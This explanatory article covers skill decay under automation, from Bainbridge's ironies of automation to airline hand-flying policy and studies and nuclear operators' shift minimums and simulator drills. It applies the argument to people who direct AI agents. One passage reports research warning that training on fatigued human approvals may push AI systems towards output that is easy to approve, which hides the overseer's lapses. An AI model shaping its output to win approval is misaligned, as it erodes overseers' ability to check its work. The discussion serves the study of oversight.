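# Practices that keep decision-makers in contact with the work they direct

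## Why organisations send decision-makers back to the work

In most large organisations, one person decides what the result should be, and subordinates or machines produce it. This lets a manager or an engineer direct far more work than anyone could do alone. But people who stop doing a kind of work stop learning from it, and they may need that learning to direct the work well. Airlines, nuclear plants, car makers and hospitals have adopted practices that periodically put people back in contact with the work, and researchers now propose similar practices for people who direct AI systems.

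In software engineering the separation can happen within a single career. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Many described a move from writing code to managing AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. One estimated that the job had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code. An engineer in that position decides what a new feature should do and when it is good enough to release, while the agents write it. A colleague said that tracking down a hard fault by hand meant reading documentation and code that did nothing to solve the problem, but that while doing so the engineer was "building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the fault, so less of that learning takes place.

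Other interviewees saw little to regret. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but thought it would come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to its earlier form. All of them were speaking to their employer without anonymity, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. Delegation has gone further since then. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 leading engineers at both companies said AI wrote all of their code.

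### Terms

An engineer who directs agents in this way is a *goal-setter*, a person who decides what to achieve and leaves the doing to others or to machines. *Execution* is carrying out the goal, including the small decisions this involves, such as which data format to use or whether an odd noise justifies stopping the line. No goal can cover all of these decisions in advance. A goal-setter who used to execute made them every day and learned the consequences of each one.

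*Skill decay* is the loss of a learned ability through lack of use. Arthur and colleagues, in a 1998 review quoted by Econlib (2016), include lost knowledge as well as lost skill. They consider the problem most serious where people receive initial training that they may then not need to use for long periods.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty a person has in noticing a fault, diagnosing it and taking over when a system has been running without them. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who, when the automation fails, struggle to understand the cause and choose the right response. Skill decay can contribute, but a person whose skills are intact can also be out of the loop because they don't know what the system has been doing for the past hour.

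*Complacency* means checking a reliable automatic system too little to catch its failures. Users of AI agents can become complacent when the agent keeps asking for permission to proceed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop looking at them closely. Practice can restore a decayed skill, but it does much less to correct complacency, such as that of a competent pilot who has not looked at the instruments for twenty minutes.

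### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the reasoning behind these practices goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators run continuous industrial processes from a control room, with some examples from aircraft.

She began with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, and the operator is left with the rest. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

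Taking over manual control requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few actions, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". They also have trouble interpreting the instruments, because an odd reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Manual control is usually needed when something is already wrong, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

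Diagnosis depends on knowledge, and Bainbridge saw two problems with it. First, people develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using it and seeing the results, and they readily recall what they use often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Second, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly after a long automatic run has no such picture and must act on very little information.

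Bainbridge argued that people cannot monitor well either, although it looks like the easier duty. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy figures without taking them in. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge in a general way whether they seem acceptable. The closest Bainbridge came to discussing the goal-setter's position was to note that passing the problem up to a supervisor does not help unless the supervisor has also kept the relevant knowledge and skill in use.

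Her last step explains why the damage can stay hidden for years. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and there was concern that they were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. An organisation that automates may therefore see no harm until its experienced people retire. A senior engineer at Anthropic made much the same point about AI. After years of programming "the hard way", the engineer could tell what a right answer should look like, but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop the same ability.

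Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer", and add a mechanism that Bainbridge did not consider. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If a tired overseer approves plans because they read fluently, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training may push the system towards output that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk of training on human feedback, and it would make the overseer's lapses increasingly hard to spot.

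### Two remedies and a limit

Bainbridge's first remedy for operators' fading skills was to let them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that suggestion is "laughable", she wrote, they must practise on a simulator. Operators at one automated plant she knew of seemed to have found the first remedy themselves. They turned the automation off at night and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site.

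How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the skill being taught. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast and accurate reactions requires a close replica. Still pictures of a control panel are enough to train people to recognise some faults. Other faults can be recognised only from changes over time, so training for them requires a moving simulation.

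A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Engineers can predict some other faults but don't know how the plant would behave, because nobody has experienced them. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies and give people practice in solving problems from the information they have. Written procedures can't cover every fault either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. Hands-on control of the real plant can in principle expose people to unknown faults, but a short spell at the controls on an ordinary day seldom will.

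### Carrying out, diagnosing and judging goals

Contact with the work might preserve any of three abilities, and people discussing lost skill often switch between them. A power plant operator *carries out the task* by bringing the plant smoothly to a new output. The operator *diagnoses* a problem by working out whether a drop in pressure means that a pump has failed or only a gauge. The plant's director *judges goals* by deciding whether the plant can deliver 10% more power this winter, given the maintenance the crew has postponed, and whether the extra power is worth the wear.

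Bainbridge's paper covers carrying out tasks and diagnosing faults, but leaves open whether automation makes people worse at judging goals. Evidence about manual skill cannot settle that question, because pilots who practise landings may land better and still have no better idea of whether the airline's timetable is realistic. This is partly because someone steering a process by hand sees within seconds whether the last correction was right, whereas the effects of a badly chosen target may take a year to appear and are mixed up with those of the market, the weather and other people's decisions. Half an hour of hands-on work therefore gives a great deal of practice in control and hardly any in choosing goals. The question is also hard to study because researchers can score how far a pilot strays from a flight path or how long an operator takes to find a fault, but have no comparable score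 for the quality of a goal. Most of them have also tested operators, who work towards targets that someone else chose.

If contact with the work helps people set goals, it most plausibly helps them judge what is feasible. Their ability to decide what they want may not need protection. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) distinguish setting preferences, which means specifying goals and payoffs, from the skill of checking output. They expect checking to erode without practice but call the setting of preferences "not obviously erodible" when people hand work to machines. This is persuasive when the question is only what to want, since a hospital director does not need to work on a ward to want fewer infections. But a usable goal also includes an estimate of how many infections the staff could prevent, by what means, and what they would have to stop doing to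 make time for it. Those facts about execution change whenever the equipment, the staff or the methods change.

Skill in operating a system could even lead decision-makers to overlook some risks. *Human control of AI systems*, a paper on the limits of human supervision, describes a bias among supervisors towards controlling technical performance at the expense of other kinds of risk. Someone who sets a system's goals and then goes back to operating it may learn more about how well it runs without learning whether it is doing the right job.

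### Watching, rehearsing and doing

These practices differ in how close they bring a person to the work. *Watching* means being present while others do it. One example is Toyota's *go-and-see* rule (*genchi genbutsu* in Japanese), under which a decision-maker examines the actual place and thing before deciding. Another is *management by walking around*, in which senior managers regularly visit the workplace to watch, listen and act on problems. Visitors can pick up current facts that no report contains, but they get no practice in the task. They can also be present and take in very little, as Bainbridge remarked about log-keeping.

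*Rehearsing* means practising without real consequences. In a *simulator drill*, such as those for nuclear operators, people work through normal or emergency tasks on a replica. Software companies do something similar in "game days" and "chaos experiments", in which engineers stage failures to see how systems and staff respond. A blog commentary on Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of automation*, names both as current ways to give operators experience. Rehearsal can expose people in an afternoon to rare faults they might not meet in ten years of ordinary work, as long as somebody has thought of those faults.

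*Doing* means carrying out real work with real results, and it takes several forms:

- A *manual operation period* is a stretch of real work that people do by hand although automation is available, as when airline pilots switch off the autopilot.
- A *currency requirement* obliges licence holders to do the work a minimum amount in each period to stay qualified.
- *Adaptive automation* shifts tasks between machine and person during operation, by schedule or by measured need.
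- *Job rotation* moves people between posts according to a plan, here between directing posts and operating posts.
- An *AI-free period* is scheduled time in which people work without AI assistance.

Doing the work exposes decision-makers to the small choices involved in carrying it out, most of which they would miss by watching or rehearsing. It is therefore probably the best of the three ways to learn what a goal will require, but it is also the one in which a mistake can hurt someone.

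### What contact costs

The most direct drawback of keeping people in the work is lost output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents an economic model of this loss over two periods. A worker's skill is the share of a standard workload that they would complete correctly alone. An AI system also completes some share of the workload when it functions, but it sometimes fails. The firm chooses how much of the work passes through the worker. As long as the worker's share is below the AI's, passing more work through the worker lowers output today. But the worker's skill in the next period depends on how much work passes through them now, as well as on their current skill. A firm that passes almost no work through the worker gets the most from the AI now but risks having a less skilled person to fall back on when it fails. The model covers an operator's skill at the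 task and has no variable for whether the firm chose the right task.

Doing the work directly adds risk. A person who is out of practice will usually control an aircraft or a reactor less precisely than the automation does, and the passengers or neighbours bear part of the danger. Rehearsal avoids that danger but takes time, instructors and equipment. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need anyone to step in and so their operators learn least from ordinary work.

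An organisation can also lose ground to a rival that leaves everything to the machine, since the rival produces more in the meantime and may stay ahead for a long time if the machine seldom fails. A worker may also take the skill to another employer after the organisation has paid to maintain it. Singh and colleagues trace this worry to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a competitive firm recoups nothing from training that is equally useful to every employer. But they also note that where firms offer similar pay, a job that builds skill attracts workers who would be driven away by a job spent approving a machine's output.

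## Airline pilots who switch off the autopilot

Hand flying, in which airline pilots disconnect the autopilot and steer the aircraft themselves, is a version of the periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended. Crews may do it, within limits, on most passenger flights. Regulators in the United States and Europe have encouraged it since 2013, but neither sets a minimum amount for passenger flights, and some airlines discourage or forbid it.

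### What the crew switches off

An airliner has several automatic systems, which the crew can use in different combinations. The *autopilot* moves the flight controls, and the *autothrottle* sets the engine power. The *flight director* calculates how the pilot should steer and shows this on the instrument display, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow it. The *flight management computer* stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg when the aircraft completes the current one.

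Hand flying gives very different practice depending on whether the flight director is also off. A pilot who disconnects only the autopilot still has the flight director to follow and a map showing the route. With the flight director off as well, the pilot flies on *raw data*, reading speed, height, heading and position from the basic instruments and working out the corrections unaided.

Airline pilots do little manual flying. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that automation is used for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The officials added that nobody had analysed the whole industry to check the figure. Flight data from three large airlines show an average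 of less than five minutes of manual flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas. Some of that manual flying is unavoidable because US rules bar the autopilot during take-off and the first 500 feet of climb unless the FAA has approved a lower height.

Other rules bar hand flying during parts of a flight. Above 29,000 feet, where jets usually cruise, reduced vertical separation lets aircraft pass 1,000 feet above or below one another, down from 2,000. Airlines must use the autopilot there to hold height accurately. Some precise arrival and departure routes also require it. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automation, and the Office of Inspector General expected opportunities for hand flying to keep shrinking. Where the autopilot is optional, the captain decides whether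 to use it, subject to the airline's policy, and regulators advise leaving the automation on when the workload is high.

### Required in the simulator, encouraged in the air

The current guidance dates from January 2013, when the FAA issued *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had shown an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low and outside airspace with reduced vertical separation, but did not require them to. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a similar bulletin that April.

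In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. US investigators determined that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the speed decay and failed to abandon the landing properly. In November 2013 the FAA issued a binding rule, but it covered only training. By 2019 airlines had to train pilots in a simulator to fly departures and arrivals by hand, to fly slowly, and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The training also had to cover recovery from stalls, from bounced landings, and from upsets, in which the aircraft has left its normal range of attitudes or speeds.

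The inspector general's auditors examined nine airlines, which they picked at random. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand fly only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines specified an amount of time for manual flying in their initial simulator programmes. A pilot who examined colleagues on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake in a graded test.

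The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain manual flying skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule was sufficient, and they left the recommendation open.

The FAA's Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory body, recommended in *Recommendation 16-9* that crews on passenger flights practise hand flying for more than the first and last thousand feet, and at times fly a whole departure and arrival by hand. It advised against quotas such as ten hours a month because it knew of no evidence for any particular target. The FAA took up both points in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a second safety alert that was also advisory. The alert said airlines "should permit and encourage" hand flying, with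 the captain deciding case by case after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA later funded a voluntary questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, with 324 planned respondents, to find out what airlines had done about the advice.

The fullest statement is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular. In it, the FAA describes manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills and asks airlines to ensure that every pilot can fly by hand at any time. It pays special attention to long flights with relief crews, on which some pilots seldom get to handle the controls. The circular also lists the manoeuvres that binding rules require airlines to train, but the FAA warns that many compulsory hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests less predictable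 ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from controllers.

EASA is more cautious than the FAA. Its revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights. It refers airlines to the FAA circular but notes that the FAA envisions extensive manual flying in normal operations, whereas EASA wants a careful assessment of the conditions first. EASA also judged that the concern did not justify a binding safety directive.

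The FAA still listed its circular as active in late 2025, so these two documents were current going into 2026. US airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in the simulator. In both the US and Europe, hand-flying practice with passengers on board remains voluntary, except where the flight itself requires hand flying.

### Control by hand

Researchers have most often measured how closely a pilot can hold a set path without automation. Ebbatson found in 2009 that flying done in the few weeks before such a test predicted the result better than total career hours. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, followed this up with pilots who get very little practice. A large European airline scheduled its pilots for the experiment as part of their duties rather than asking for volunteers, who are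 more likely to be good pilots.

In simulators, 27 captains flew a long-haul Airbus A340 and 30 first officers flew a short-haul A320. After the pilots abandoned one approach near Munich, the experimenters disabled the autopilot. The pilots then had to land by hand on raw data, following the two radio beams of the instrument landing system, which mark the line to the runway and the angle of descent. Seven captains (26%) strayed beyond the limits that apply in a licence test, compared with two first officers (7%). The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6.

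The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how well they held the beams, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul first officers, so rank cannot explain the gap, although aircraft type still might.

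Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots whose schedules already differed and did not assign some crews to hand fly more. Their results therefore support frequent landings as practice, but cannot show how much an extra hand-flown arrival would add. They recommended tailored training, or schedules that move long-haul pilots onto short-haul flights.

Pilots' own accounts of how much they fly by hand may also be unreliable. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the circuits that aircraft fly while waiting. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overstated how much they did, or usually had the flight director on.

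Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) reached a milder verdict in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study from NASA and two universities. The volunteers were sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew a simulated arrival three times, with different amounts of automation, at an airport that was new to most of them. Each time they had to keep to three speeds, three altitudes and three courses, so the group had 48 assignments of each kind per arrival.

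| Misses on arrival | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed off by more than 10 knots | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Altitude off by more than 300 feet | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |

The differences on arrival were not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it, was partly to blame. Few pilots strayed from the radio beams on the final approach, and those who did noticed quickly and abandoned the landing. Control was worst in the missed approach, the busy climb away from the runway, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

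Casner and colleagues called these skills "mostly intact" but rusty, while Haslbeck and colleagues called their own findings dramatic. The conclusions differ partly because Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, and Haslbeck and colleagues applied the stricter licensing limit. The pilots in Haslbeck's study had also not chosen to take part. Together, the two studies suggest that most airline pilots keep enough control to avoid gross errors, but that a sizeable minority of those who seldom land would fail a test.

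### Keeping track and finding faults

Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All of them had learned to do this in early training, but none still practised it. They could still work the equipment, and only one had trouble tuning a beacon and only one had trouble flying to it. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were on the chart and deciding what came next.

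Of the sixteen pilots, four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course, and seven missed, by two nautical miles or more, the point where they should have abandoned the approach. Three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading while climbing away. One pilot made none of these errors.

To test diagnosis, the experimenters gave each pilot three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that warns of them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. Fewer then compared the suspect instrument with the others, and when the altimeter lagged, twelve of the sixteen followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. A blockage then made every airspeed reading false. All but one pilot slowed down until the *stick shaker*, which warns of an approaching stall, went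 off. Most lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between four and thirteen.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar contrast in 1971, when they trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' scanning and control had held up, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated. The 747 pilots, unlike these, had been flying all along, but a computer had been doing the navigation.

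The study has weaknesses as evidence that the pilots lost skill. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' training and from what they said about their practice since. Three of the sixteen did not report much early training in interpreting puzzling instrument readings, and may never have been good at it. The second pilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out problems, whereas on a real flight a colleague might have caught some of the errors.

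### Whether hand flying practises the right thing

On this evidence, the most common kind of hand flying exercises the more durable skill. Eleven of the sixteen pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to stay sharp. Two sometimes turned off the flight director too. With the flight director on, the pilot steers towards a cue while the computer works out the correction, follows the route and determines when the next leg begins. Casner and colleagues thought this practice probably wasn't enough even to keep up the habit of scanning the instruments.

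Switching off more systems brings back more of the mental work. Casner told Inside Science that with everything off, crews have to build and update their own picture of where they are, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The FAA also recognises that raw-data flying may mean flying without the moving map or the flight management system. But the combinations it lists for crews to practise on passenger flights vary only the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. A pilot could work through the whole list with the route still on the map and never practise the task at which the 747 pilots did worst.

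A stronger case for hand flying may be that it keeps a pilot's mind on the flight. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate without it. That is plausible, but the study had only sixteen pilots and did not test the habit experimentally, so tiredness or a general lack of care could explain both the wandering and the errors. It also did not test whether pilots who had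 just flown by hand paid closer attention once the autopilot was back on.

Finding faults is harder to practise by hand-flying, because faults seldom occur on an ordinary arrival. Seven of the Boeing 747 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may rehearse only a few familiar failures. An earlier NASA study, described in the inspector general's audit, found that the responses pilots learn for scripted emergencies may not carry over to less predictable ones.

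Pilots also need to understand the automation itself. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the FAA, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) put 24 pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight management system and the autopilot modes work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control. Gathering information, combining it and making rough estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning and prediction. Hand flying could give pilots practice at making rough estimates, but it can't refresh their knowledge of automatic modes that are switched off.

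Half of the pilots also struggled to program and check a holding pattern, and time away from flying made no difference. The groups were small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regular flying does not maintain pilots' skill at tasks that rarely come up.

In one scenario, pilots had to make a judgement similar to the one goal-setters make when they decide whether a goal is feasible. During a climb at high altitude, a controller made a request that forced a choice between speed and rate of climb, and the pilot could accept or refuse. Across the study, Lubold and colleagues found clear differences between pilots in planning and prediction, but time away from flying did not explain them. This is weak evidence that such judgement may not depend on recent practice. All the pilots had once been current in the aircraft, so the study could not show what happens to somebody who has never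 done the work or who stopped ten years ago.

Pilots can also practise the vulnerable skills with the automation on. Under standard procedure, crews are already supposed to follow the computer's work, for example by estimating for themselves when the descent should begin or by checking a new course against the chart. Casner and colleagues proposed encouraging this active monitoring, or having pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on computer-based simulators. In a 1994 study, US investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. But Casner and colleagues weren't sure that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

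Hand flying is therefore a reasonable way to maintain manual control skills, provided that pilots sometimes do it on raw data. It gives some practice in navigation if the crew also stops relying on the computer's route, but very little in diagnosing faults. Manual control may also be the easiest of these skills to regain. Puentes reported in a 2011 thesis, quoted by RASG-PA, that pilots recovered up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of resuming practice, though that could be too slow if the autopilot disconnects near the ground.

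### Lost precision, workload and company policy

The clearest drawback of flying by hand is reduced precision. In the 747 simulator, pilots missed 2% of their assigned altitudes on arrival with the autopilot on and 10% by hand. The misses with the flight director on averaged 968 feet, almost the full vertical gap between two aircraft in airspace with reduced vertical separation. Those errors came from five assignments in a simulator, at lower altitudes where crews may fly by hand, but they help explain why regulators require the autopilot in cruise.

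Hand flying also takes up attention. The pilot at the controls has fewer stray thoughts, which makes it attractive as practice, but also less capacity for anything else. The FAA advises that the other pilot take over as many unrelated tasks as possible, such as messages to the company, which adds to that pilot's workload. This is one reason the captain is supposed to weigh traffic, weather and fatigue before disconnecting the autopilot.

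The effect on fuel use is harder to assess. The inspector general's audit mentions fuel economy among the reasons for cockpit automation and fuel savings among the benefits of reduced vertical separation, but gives no figure for the extra fuel used when pilots fly an arrival by hand. The amount is probably small as long as crews practise only during climb and descent, since the rules require the autopilot for most of the cruise.

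Company policy may limit practice more than any of these drawbacks. EASA found that some European airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. RASG-PA summarises a survey of 5,650 respondents by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Respondents agreed that manual skills fade without regular practice, and a significant number said that their own had. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62% said their airline did not support manual flying without limitations, and 70% said it supported manual flying within specific limits. These are pilots' impressions of their skills and their employers' rules, and Gillen's volunteers had shown how far such impressions can differ from test results.

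Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report in the aviation training press, describes more recent flight data from a talk by Sunjoo Advani, head of the company International Development of Technology. In these data, 25 to 30% of pilots at one airline outside Europe used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings that followed were not necessarily classed as bad, so an airline that looked only at landings could miss the problem. The data come from a single airline and cannot show whether its pilots had lost a skill or had learned a poor technique to begin with.

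Advani's company also surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over twenty airlines, who help decide how much automation crews should use. About 30% admitted to having limited knowledge of how well their own pilots fly manually. Most favoured practising manual flying on passenger flights, but respondents were divided on whether any of it should be compulsory. Some said that less experienced pilots hand fly less than their seniors, and so miss the experience that would make them confident enough to try.

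Pilots are reluctant to fly by hand partly because of flight data monitoring, in which an airline's computers flag any flight that departs from set limits. Respondents told Advani's company that pilots avoid hand flying because they don't want to be flagged. EASA recommends the same monitoring so that airlines can see whether manual practice is making flights less precise and adjust their policies. RASG-PA advises airlines to tolerate wider variation from practising crews until their skill improves, and to persuade pilots that they will not be punished for flying by hand.

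## Nuclear operators: minimum shifts and simulator drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run reactors and gives them far less choice about practice than regulators give airlines. A licence holder must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass tests every year. These requirements apply to supervisors as well as the operators who handle the controls.

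The NRC issues two kinds of licence. An *operator* may handle a reactor's controls. A *senior operator* may also direct the other operators, and usually does so on shift. Senior operators therefore set goals on a small scale. For example, they may decide how fast the reactor should cool and leave a colleague to work the valves.

### Minimum shifts

The conditions of a licence appear in section 55.53 of the NRC's rules, under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The text in force in August 2026 requires licence holders at power plants to "actively perform the functions" of an operator or senior operator on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the person fills a crew position that requires a licence and takes responsibility for its duties, so a manager who watches others work in the control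 room gets no credit. At research reactors and others that do not generate power, the minimum is four hours per quarter.

Someone who works full time in the control room meets the minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter within two weeks. The rule matters more for people who have moved to other jobs but kept their licences, such as managers and instructors. For them, the shifts take up about 11% of a quarter's working time, based on a 40-hour week.

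People who fall short of the minimum shifts keep their licence but may not use it. To return, they must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an operator or senior operator, in the position they will fill. The hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. A representative of the company that runs the plant must then certify that their qualifications are current. Senior operators who supervise only fuel handling need one shift instead, and staff at non-power reactors need six hours.

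Tours and handovers do little for manual skill, but they help operators learn which pump is out for repair and which gauge has been reading high. Bainbridge's operators came in early to get this kind of information. Ordinary shifts probably have much the same value, because the crew rarely needs to touch the controls when a reactor is running steadily at full power. The minimum shift requirement therefore looks better suited to keeping people's knowledge of the plant current than to preserving their ability to handle an emergency.

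### Tests every year

Licence holders practise for emergencies in the *requalification programme*, which section 55.59 governs. Each programme may last no more than 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Licence holders must pass a comprehensive written examination every two years and an operating test every year. In the operating test, they must show that they understand and can perform a broad sample of tasks.

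The standard programme includes lectures and a list of 27 operations and faults. Crews must go through twelve of these every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, changing its power by hand, and coping with a loss of coolant or electricity. They must go through the other fifteen every two years, including stuck control rods and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. Crews may use a simulator for anything they do not perform at the plant.

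A plant can depart from this list if the NRC approves a programme based on a "systems approach to training", in which the plant decides what to teach by analysing the job. Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, published in March 2026, requires this approach for continuing training. The eCFR text of Part 53 keeps the 24-month limit.

Under the standard programme, senior operators receive credit for an exercise if they direct it while somebody else works the controls. A supervisor could therefore complete the whole cycle without operating the controls. That supervisor would still practise reading the plant's condition, choosing a response and telling others what to do, which would be their job in a real emergency.

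The rules also call for simulator exercises to use the plant's Technical Specifications as much as possible. These are binding limits on, among other things, how long a reactor may keep running when a safety system is out of service. Applying them is the part of a drill closest to judging a goal, because the supervisor must decide whether the plant may keep producing power. But the supervisor mostly works out what a written limit requires, and does not have to weigh the value of the power against the wear on the plant. The rules do not cover the executives who make that judgement unless they hold a licence.

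Until March 1994, operators had to pass a requalification examination conducted by NRC staff. The following year, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* alerted plants to deficiencies and weaknesses that inspectors had found in requalification programmes. Plants now normally run the tests, although the NRC may demand copies or give a test itself. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should also observe control rooms and requalification training each quarter, unless the plant's schedule makes it sensible to wait. A high pass rate would be weak evidence that the training works, because the company grading the test needs those operators back on shift.

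These rules may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a February slide deck, lists the operator licensing rules among those under revision. The resulting proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Hale's list of the main changes does not mention the shift minimum or the testing cycle. The final rule should appear in March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

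### A drill on a small leak

Instructors vary the faults between drills. A typical drill might involve a small leak in a pressurised-water reactor, in which pumps push hot water through the core at high pressure.

The drill starts with a briefing like the handover at the start of a shift. The instructors tell the crew how much power the reactor is producing, which equipment is out of service and what work is due. They do not mention the faults to come. The crew checks the panels and takes over. After a few quiet minutes, a gauge may fail, giving the crew a minor problem to deal with.

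Then the pressure and the water level in the cooling system begin to fall. Radiation and humidity rise inside the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. The crew has to work out that water is escaping and that this is not another faulty gauge. The reactor shuts down automatically, or an operator shuts it down first, and emergency pumps start injecting water. The senior operator reads out each step of the emergency procedure, and the other operators carry it out and report what they find.

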